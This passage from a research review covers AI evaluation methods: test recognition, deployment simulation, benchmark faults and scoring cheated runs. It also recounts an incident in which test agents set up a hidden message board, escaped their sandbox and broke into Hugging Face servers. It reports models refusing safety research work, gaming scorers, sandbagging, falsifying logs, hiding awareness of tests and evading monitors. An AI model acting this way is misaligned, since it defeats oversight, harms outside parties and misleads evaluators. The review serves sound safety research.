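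They found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused the work, especially when the research aimed to reduce a model's self-preservation or its readiness to report wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice during the team's own work, once when asked to reformat text describing the test scenarios and once when asked to edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. These are only two anecdotes, but they show that the refusals were not just a response to the simulated setting.

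*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), a follow-up by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, adds tests that start partway through a sabotage attempt. The testers cut off an artificial record of sabotage and ask the model to continue, according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). Ahlqvist and colleagues report that some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of the follow-up's audits.

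Newer models also recognise the institute's tests more often. O'Brien reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified them 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. The figures quoted earlier are probably lower because the question was asked differently, but they show the same trend.

### Building tests from real usage

Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed "production evaluations" in December 2025 as a way to avoid inventing scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a larger study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in June 2026, calls the method deployment simulation.

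1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying information, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They discard the older model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grading model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given kind is the forecast for real use.
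5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

To find out whether models notice that they are being tested, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write the replies. They then used separate copies of it to classify each conversation as real use or a test and to read the chains of thought.

| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
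|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

If $r$ and $q$ were taken from the first column, the coding agent with failure rates of 0.1% and 5% would show a bias of about 4.6 percentage points in the traditional tests and about 0.01 percentage points in the simulation. A model's answers when asked are only a rough guide to what it would notice unasked, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

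The comparison is easier than a real forecast in one respect. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas an unreleased model has to continue an older model's, and EvalDetectBench found that replacing the last few replies leaves traces of the original writer. One forecast is reassuring, though. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it stated that it was in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, close to the 2.2 the researchers later measured in real use.

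### What the simulation predicted and missed

The team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the simulation and, on 20 April, filed the new forecasts used in the published results. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The simulation accurately forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools. It predicted 198 cases per 100,000 replies, up from 65 for GPT-5.2, and the actual figure was 207. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the researchers found 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a closer forecast.

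That assumption was hard to beat overall, because GPT-5.4's rates were similar to GPT-5.2's for many kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted seven.

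OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the typical error at a factor of 1.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The team estimates that without these differences, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would be a factor of about 2.5.

Simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running it then. The team knew of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. There is therefore limited evidence that the audit would catch other new kinds of misalignment, since it comes from one fairly common behaviour found in retrospect.

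Privacy limits which conversations can be used and who can use them. The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Outside testers have no access to these records. When the team instead used WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough for a rough estimate, at least for OpenAI's own models.

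Rare behaviour is harder to measure. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

Long agent tasks are hard to recreate because the results of tool calls depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools in about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. Another copy of GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real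 one in 49.5% of pairs when the simulator had these resources, and in 11.6% when it did not. The first figure is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but the researchers tuned the simulator against that same judge, and each comparison covered only a session's last turn.

Some testers add an opportunity to misbehave to real sessions, so that they can test situations that rarely occur naturally. LURE, by Ivanov and Africa (2026), replays a real agent session and adds one request that tests alignment. Ivanov says he could make such tests indistinguishable from real usage. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* starts from coding sessions that contain no known misbehaviour. These sessions are public, so outside testers can obtain them too. In both designs, most of the material is real, but the tester still supplies the part that tests the model's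 behaviour.

### How training teaches recognition

Models may learn to think about tests because it helps them score well in training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied versions of o3 saved during its capability training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment scenarios. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model was not just mentioning alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in general increased in both kinds of test.

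During such training, a program or model scores each answer, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a high score. Working out what the scorer checks can raise the score on many tasks, so the habit can spread to situations that only appear to be scored. The researchers ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model mentions graders more because it writes more. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed.

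Incentives also affected how often the model remarked on being evaluated. In a question-answering test, these remarks became much more common over the course of training when the researchers told the model that a high score would block its release, but not when they said that a low score would.

Alignment training can more directly teach a model to recognise tests, by showing it scenarios that resemble later ones. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites results from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios "very similar to ones we used in training". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. The same post reports that the evaluation group METR found Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well on the published prompts of one alignment test but not on paraphrases of them. METR took this as a sign that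 training had fitted the model to those particular prompts.

Developers can keep test scenarios out of training and have outsiders hold some of them privately. This should prevent the kind of familiarity that Sonnet 4.5 showed, but it would not have prevented the rise in o3. It also means giving up useful training material. OpenAI built tests from real incidents with long-running agents and found that improving its models' results on them led to safer behaviour in production. A reasonable compromise is to train on some scenarios and test on others that differ in more than wording.

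### Why penalising the remarks may only hide recognition

A developer could lower the model's reward whenever its reasoning mentions a test. Because the penalty depends only on the text, the model could avoid it equally well by no longer recognising tests or by no longer writing that it does. Leaving out a sentence is probably easier to learn than losing an ability that earns rewards elsewhere in training. The Qwen model trained not to mention tests while still marking its answers shows that a model can recognise tests without writing that it does.

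Even ordinary alignment training raises the problem. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, where an agent has a reason to falsify a log, metagaming in o3 fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between late capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or was still thinking about the grader without writing it down. But in the test where a high score would block release, both metagaming and deliberate underperformance became more common over the same period.

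According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic unintentionally trained against the chain of thought in about 7.8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos's activations later showed signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the turns in Anthropic's audits, and in most of those turns the model wrote nothing about it. The post suggests that the two may be connected, but nobody has compared Mythos with a version trained without the error.

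Written remarks can also become harder to find even if training doesn't penalise them. Over o3's training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to whoever was grading the model, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this. Hobbhahn sees no clear remedy that doesn't risk hiding awareness instead of reducing it. For now, developers have good reason to keep these remarks out of the training reward and to use them to check other detection methods.

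### Whether better models will outpace better disguises

If each generation of models is better at spotting tests, making tests more realistic may help only for a short time, and the results of Ahlqvist and colleagues support this worry. In a separate experiment on three Claude models, they used 11 rounds of criticism and revision and a different rule for choosing the most convincing version. The win rate rose from 66% to 83% for the small Haiku 4.5, from 12% to 35% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 3% to 11% for the more capable Opus 4.7.

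They also repeated the institute's check with newer models, starting tests from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions. With the better of their two methods, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, whereas the institute's models had been close to chance. The two teams used different simulations and transcripts, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the difference.

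However, a model can only use differences that exist. Suppose it labels a session as a test whenever what it observes falls in some set $A$. Then $r$ is the probability of $A$ in tests, written $P_T(A)$, and $q$ is its probability in real use, $P_U(A)$. Whatever set the model chooses,

$$r-q \le \max_A\,[P_T(A)-P_U(A)]$$

The right-hand side is a limit that depends only on the tests and real use. A more capable model can get closer to this limit but can't exceed it. If tests and real use look exactly alike, the limit is zero.

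The objection is therefore strongest against invented scenarios, which differ from real use in many small ways that a better model can learn to notice. It is much weaker against replayed conversations, where only the new reply and any simulated tools differ from real use. High-stakes scenarios fall between the two. Models do not yet do much high-stakes work, so there are few real sessions to replay, and the planted request may itself reveal the test.

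As a model gets better at recognising tests, it also gets better at criticising their disguises, so using the tested model as the critic helps the disguises keep up with its ability to detect them. But this gives the model some influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that a model used this influence to help itself, though they did not investigate this in depth.

### Keeping the system unsure, or making its behaviour consistent

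The gap $r-q$ also closes if the system suspects a test during real use. Ivanov considers this by-product acceptable, because the important thing is that models can't tell tests from real use. A developer could encourage this suspicion by running realistic tests often, so that any session that seems ordinary might be a test.

This makes the test more accurate, but its effect on safety depends on how the system behaves when it suspects a test. The coding agent in the earlier example is more careful when it suspects a test, so raising $q$ from 10% to 90% would cut its failure rate with customers from 4.51% to 0.59%. If its failure rates under the two beliefs were swapped, because it thought nothing in a test has consequences, the same change would raise the rate from 0.59% to 4.51%. UK AISI (2026) reports that some models already state in real use that they are in a simulation, and a system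 that treats real people and computers as simulated can do serious harm.

There is little evidence that developers can maintain such doubt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that gamed its task despite a warning that a person might review the answers. The model often reasoned that the warning was a bluff. A model that behaves well only because it fears being watched can also misbehave when it thinks nobody is looking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that its actions are less likely to be logged.

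Training for consistent behaviour aims to make $b_R$ equal to $b_T$, so that recognising a test no longer changes how the system behaves. This would be better than disguising tests, since it doesn't require deceiving the system and would still work if the system got better at recognising them. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which trained o3 and o4-mini against deception. The training seemed to help less in conversations that resembled real use than in tests, and OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained. This is only an indirect trial of the idea, because the training taught rules against deception and did not directly reward the models for behaving the same way whether or not they believed they were being tested.

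In later work, OpenAI offers a more direct measure of consistency. It defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change, whether or not it mentions a grader. A developer could train a model to reduce that sensitivity, but the model might learn to ignore only the kinds of cues that appear in training. To check for this, the developer would need new sessions that the model believes are real use.

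## Removing faults from tasks and scoring

Faulty tasks make a test's results wrong even if the system can't recognise the test. Some tasks are impossible to complete as intended. Others leave out something the scorer requires, or have an answer the system can look up. The score then depends partly on memory, luck or skill at finding faults, and less on the ability the designer wanted to measure.

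Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. To show that a score is misleading, an auditor must establish that the test allowed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the scorer gave credit for the result. Reading a hidden file does not make an agent's score misleading if the file has no effect on its answer.

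An agent can earn a misleading score without being dishonest. One task asked an agent to discover a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design is public knowledge, and the agent wrote it out with no sign of having searched for one itself. It received full marks.

Shao and colleagues used a language model to audit 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. They found shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the transcripts from one science benchmark and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, another of the benchmarks. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcuts, the shortcuts raised them by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

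### What agents do with impossible tasks

*ExploitGym* (2026) is a cybersecurity benchmark of 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. But some flaws can't be exploited this way, and it is not always easy to tell which.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI states that no model produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) over many attempts. During the runs that led to the incident, agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. The agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss any given unsolved task as any given solved one.

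An unsolved task may be possible but very hard. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a separate estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. If that share applies to the tasks, 269 to 359 of them cannot be solved as intended, well above the 198 unsolved tasks. Then either the estimate is too high or models obtained the correct flag for at least 70 tasks by some other route.

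OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could also have got full marks by submitting flags derived from published information about the benchmark. They had worked out how to derive these flags but didn't submit them, because they wrongly believed that a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents then put most of their joint effort into deceiving this imagined reviewer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on a search for solutions.

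Both accounts treat the impossible tasks as an important cause. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up, and that an agent's chance of joining in could rise with the difficulty of its task and how much reasoning it was allowed. These figures don't distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones. A very hard task also leaves a persistent agent with a large budget and no progress, so repairing the impossible tasks would probably have reduced the probing without ending it.

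### When training rewards probing

Faulty tasks can also teach a model to look for faults. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library and was allowed to compare its version's outputs with those of the hidden original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no option for this. The agent explored its surroundings, gained more control over the machine than anyone had intended, and changed the time.

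Both agents received a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely in later runs. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during the charted part of one training run. Without a comparison run on repaired tasks, nobody knows how much of the rise the faults caused. Reasoning about graders probably became more common during o3's training in the same way.

The probing was especially common when tools or internet access that the agent expected were missing or broken. A sound task can therefore become faulty when a server goes down. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its runs make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable as intended. A tester with a few hundred tasks can do more, by having the harness record outages and repeating any affected runs.

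Telling the agent to stay within bounds takes less work than repairing tasks, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. ExploitGym's instructions clearly stated that only the specified flaw counted, yet agents tried hard to get around this. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI's production coding harness and system prompt cut the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier rate. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, told agents not to rely on shortcuts that made the score misleading. Adding a request to judge the validity of each experiment did not consistently reduce reward hacking across 71 matched pairs of runs. Even when an instruction works, the fault remains in the task, and the next model may ignore the instruction.

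### Answers within reach

A test's answers can be within a model's reach without anyone noticing. BrowseComp asks models to find answers on the web, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so by finding and using the answer key. The benchmark's designers had encrypted the answers, but anyone could find what was needed to decrypt them online. The Decoder reports that the model identified the benchmark in only two of 1,266 tasks, and that Anthropic, which disclosed the case in March 2026, does not call it an alignment failure.

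Anthropic's improved checks flagged 11 unintended solutions in the runs where several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those tasks, the model still solved eight, so its total score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged solutions in its equivalent runs, but it solved only five of those tasks without the leaks.

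Memory can have a similar effect, and OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show how it combines with badly written tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. Each pairs a reported fault with the tests that programmers wrote for the real repair. The agent sees the report and the code, but not the tests. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

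OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs without that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

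OpenAI audited only problems that often went unsolved, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

A model can pass a test with an unstated requirement if it has memorised the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, it correctly recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce original repairs or exact wording from some problems. A model may score higher on these problems only because its training data included more of the benchmark.

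OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

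The faults included vague or misleading instructions, tests that were too strict, and tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. The best model's 80.3% pass rate means it passed 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound on these counts, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Incomplete tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

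### Checking tasks before the test

Before an agent attempts a task, someone should complete it by the intended route, in the same sandbox, and get a pass from the same scorer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch AI runs only the 484 of the 500 problems that it has validated on its own systems.

A reference solution that passes the tests is not enough to show that a task is fair. Every SWE-bench problem came with one, but many were still unfair because the tests had been written to fit that particular solution. It is better evidence if a skilled person can complete the task from the agent's instructions alone, without having seen the tests or the solution. The designer should also give the scorer several correct solutions that differ in style and check that it accepts them all.

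This standard is hard to meet in tests of dangerous capabilities. The most informative tasks may be ones that nobody has solved, and removing them would limit the test to what people can already do. A designer can keep unsolved tasks in their own set and report those results separately. These tasks also need smaller budgets and stronger containment, since agents discussed ExploitGym's unsolved tasks more than its other tasks.

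The easiest way to check a scorer is to run an agent that does nothing. If an empty submission passes, the task or the scorer is broken. Shao and colleagues check for empty or invalid submissions that receive credit, among other problems, in their audit. They note that such submissions can produce a misleading score without any strategy on the agent's part. Submitting deliberately incomplete solutions can also reveal weak tests, like those in SWE-bench Pro that passed partial repairs.

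An agent told to find faults can uncover problems that one that does nothing can't. It tries to pass without doing the intended work, and the designer fixes whatever it exploits. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, used trials of this kind during development. The agent needs containment at least as strong as in the real test, because it has been told to look for weaknesses. If it finds no faults, a more capable agent or one with a larger budget still might, so the designer has to repeat the check when a more capable model arrives. Shao and colleagues recommend another audit after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or scorer.

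Answers should be stored where the agent can't reach them, even if it takes control of its sandbox. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives each task two scorers. The agent can read one and, in some tasks, edit it. The other runs in an isolated container and recomputes the result from data that the agent doesn't have. If the visible score is much higher than the independent one, the agent has probably exploited the visible scorer or overfitted to it.

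Isolation doesn't help if the agent already knows the answer or can work it out. OpenAI recommends password protection for published benchmarks, and marker strings that let developers filter the material out of training data. These precautions depend on other people being careful, so private tasks written by specialists are safer, though more expensive. For tasks on the live web, the designer also has to search for leaked answers before each round of testing. If the harness generates a secret string as proof of success, the string should be fresh, random and not revealed by any published code or paper.

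### Giving credit for stopping

Most benchmarks give an agent zero for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, the same score it would get for giving up. A model trained on such scores has no incentive to stop and report the problem, since anything else it tries might earn a reward. Designers can change this by including some tasks known to be impossible and giving full credit on them for a correct report with reasons.

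Suppose an agent is 90% sure its task is impossible and thinks an attempt to fool the scorer has a 20% chance of success. If reporting that the task is impossible earns nothing, trying to fool the scorer has the higher expected score, 0.2 compared with 0. If a correct report earns full credit, reporting has the higher expected score, 0.9 compared with 0.2. This calculation matters only for a system that pursues the score, as the ExploitGym agents appear to have done.

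Scoring must credit an agent for reporting a task as impossible only if it really is. Otherwise the agent could report every hard task as impossible, which would also be an easy way to sandbag. Mixing solvable and impossible tasks exposes false reports. The impossible tasks also help evaluators find faults and shortcuts, because an agent can't pass them any other way.

There is little direct evidence that giving models credit for stopping would reduce probing. OpenAI has a related plan to train its models to be more honest about their limits and failures, but it has not published a comparison of models trained with and without such credit.

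### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can reveal shortcuts that don't show in the final result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that in between 27% and 78% of reported successes, agents reached the right end state but broke the required procedure. Some of these breaches may be harmless, but a scorer that checks only the end state can't distinguish them from serious ones.

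Reading long agent runs entirely by hand is too slow. OWE-Bench has language models read every trial, and people then check each finding against the agent's commands, the instructions and the scorer. It counts an attempt only if the agent took action and its commands show the purpose. Written reasoning can support a finding but is not required, because models differ greatly in how much they reveal. Attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed still count.

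Model reviewers did well in one comparison. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) had a model judge examine 90 runs from another benchmark whose auditors had already ruled on cheating. The judge flagged ten of the 11 runs that the auditors had found guilty. It missed the other because the record did not include the script in which the agent cheated, so a better judge would have missed it too. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 60%.

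The agent must also be unable to alter the record of its run. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of which appeared to be small trials of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The agents became interested in falsification because they believed someone would check how they had obtained the flag. An agent that knows about a review may try to defeat it, so the harness should keep its own log outside the sandbox.

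### Scoring a run in which the agent cheated

Even after a reviewer finds cheating in a run, someone has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment, or uses strategies that the task disallows, to get a better result. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

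| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The treatments differ in what they assume the model would have done without the shortcut. Let $s$ be the share of runs that succeed honestly and $c$ the share in which the agent cheats. Let $\theta$ be the share of cheated runs that would have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not existed. The success rate that the tester wants is then

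$$s+\theta c$$

Counting cheated runs as failures sets $\theta$ to 0, which assumes that the model could not have done any of those tasks properly. Counting them as successes sets $\theta$ to 1. Discarding them gives a success rate of $s/(1-c)$, which is the same as setting $\theta$ to that value. This assumes that the model would have done as well on the cheated runs as on the rest.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs on tasks of the same length, an agent succeeds honestly in 30, fails honestly in 40 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester discards the cheated runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so it is longer than the length of these tasks if cheating counts as success and shorter under the other two methods. If the agent cheats often on the longest tasks, counting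 those runs as successes leaves few failures for estimating the limit of its ability, and the estimated time horizon can become enormous.

Discarding the runs can inflate a score, because agents are likely to cheat most on tasks where they are stuck. As a rough check, the BrowseComp re-runs give a $\theta$ of 8/11 (0.73) for Opus 4.6 and 5/11 (0.45) for Sonnet 4.6, compared with overall scores of about 87% and 82%. Chance could explain the difference for Opus but is unlikely to explain the larger one for Sonnet. Discarding the flagged runs would therefore have overstated Sonnet's score, and counting them as failures would have understated both models' scores.

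METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheated runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that these tasks take people between a few minutes and a full day, so even 71 hours is an extrapolation.

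The 11.3-hour estimate has the narrowest interval, but it assumes that $\theta$ is 0 and depends on how well METR detected cheating. It is too low if the model could have done some of the tasks it cheated on properly, and too high if METR missed some cheating and counted those runs as successes. The prompts and the wording of the tasks may also have affected how often the model cheated. The confidence intervals don't account for these uncertainties.

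METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. These led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models in software and research tasks, and it concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures, and those benchmarks may have faults too.

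If a tester can repair the fault, rerunning the affected tasks gives a direct estimate of $\theta$. If that is impractical, reporting the results under all three treatments shows how much they depend on the choice of treatment. If a model is below a developer's danger threshold under all three, the choice doesn't affect the decision, but if it is below under only one, the test hasn't settled whether the model is below the threshold. The report should also state how often the agent cheated and how the tester looked for cheating. OWE-Bench publishes every deliberate attempt found in its audited runs, with the reward received, and lists 11 borderline cases that were not counted.

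### Whether finding a shortcut deserves credit

One objection to removing these faults is that finding shortcuts is itself a capability. Programmers reuse existing code and look for easier routes, and OpenAI says that finding hidden efficiencies can be the desired behaviour. The objection is stronger for cybersecurity tests. An agent that fails its assigned exercise but breaks into the system running the test has shown a more worrying skill than the exercise was built to measure. If evaluators only report that the agent failed, they leave out the most important result.

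An agent's ability to find and exploit faults in a task should be reported separately from its ability to complete the task. One well-documented case supports the claim that the agent can exploit such faults, but not that it could complete the original task. Combining the two abilities in one score produces figures like METR's 270 hours, which no one should read as the length of project that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete for a customer.

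Accidental faults are also a poor measure of a model's skill at finding faults, because nobody knows how many there are or how hard they are to find. A model that finds three may be better than one that finds none, or may only have had easier tasks. Planted shortcuts, as in BaitBench, give every model the same opportunities, but a capable model may notice that they were planted and leave them alone for that reason.

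Whether a solution counts as a shortcut depends on the claim the test has to support. A customer who needs a sorting network would be glad to get the best published design, so the agent that reproduced it deserves full marks as a practical assistant. The same run doesn't show a developer whether the agent can make discoveries of its own.

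## Containing a system while it is tested

An agent that looks for faults in its task may also find them in its sandbox. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started inside OpenAI's test environment. Impossible tasks and training that had rewarded probing gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. The containment's design explains how they reached another company's servers and why nobody stopped them for weeks after the first warnings.

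### From a missing file to an intrusion

OpenAI ran each agent in its own environment, often without internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that could download packages from the internet for them. Many agents used the same credentials for this service.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. According to OpenAI, the agent guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. The shared credentials already let agents store files there, so they didn't have to exploit any flaw. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the service send their requests to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and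 an agent using the board.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. It went on for another week, until heavy use by the agents brought the service down late on 4 July.

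While investigating the outage, responders found that the agents had administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board, although responders had linked it to the alert of 27 June. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

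By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt service and set up a new board. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. From 11 to 13 July, agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to high-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

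Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its systems before the two companies' security teams made contact. OpenAI's next security alert came on 19 July, the day agents took over one of its own research clusters. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and linked the agents to the intrusion.

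### The outside review and its limits

Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. Of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others.

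The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. They had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

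The 1,200 figure is still fairly solid, because a plain text search found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board's location. The 700 figure probably depends more on how the AI analysts interpreted what the agents were doing.

For someone designing containment, the biggest limit of the METR review is its scope. It did not cover the events during training, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the planned repairs. The explanation of why the barriers failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which had outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings. OpenAI's account is detailed and often unflattering, but the METR review can't be used to confirm it.

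### Where the containment failed

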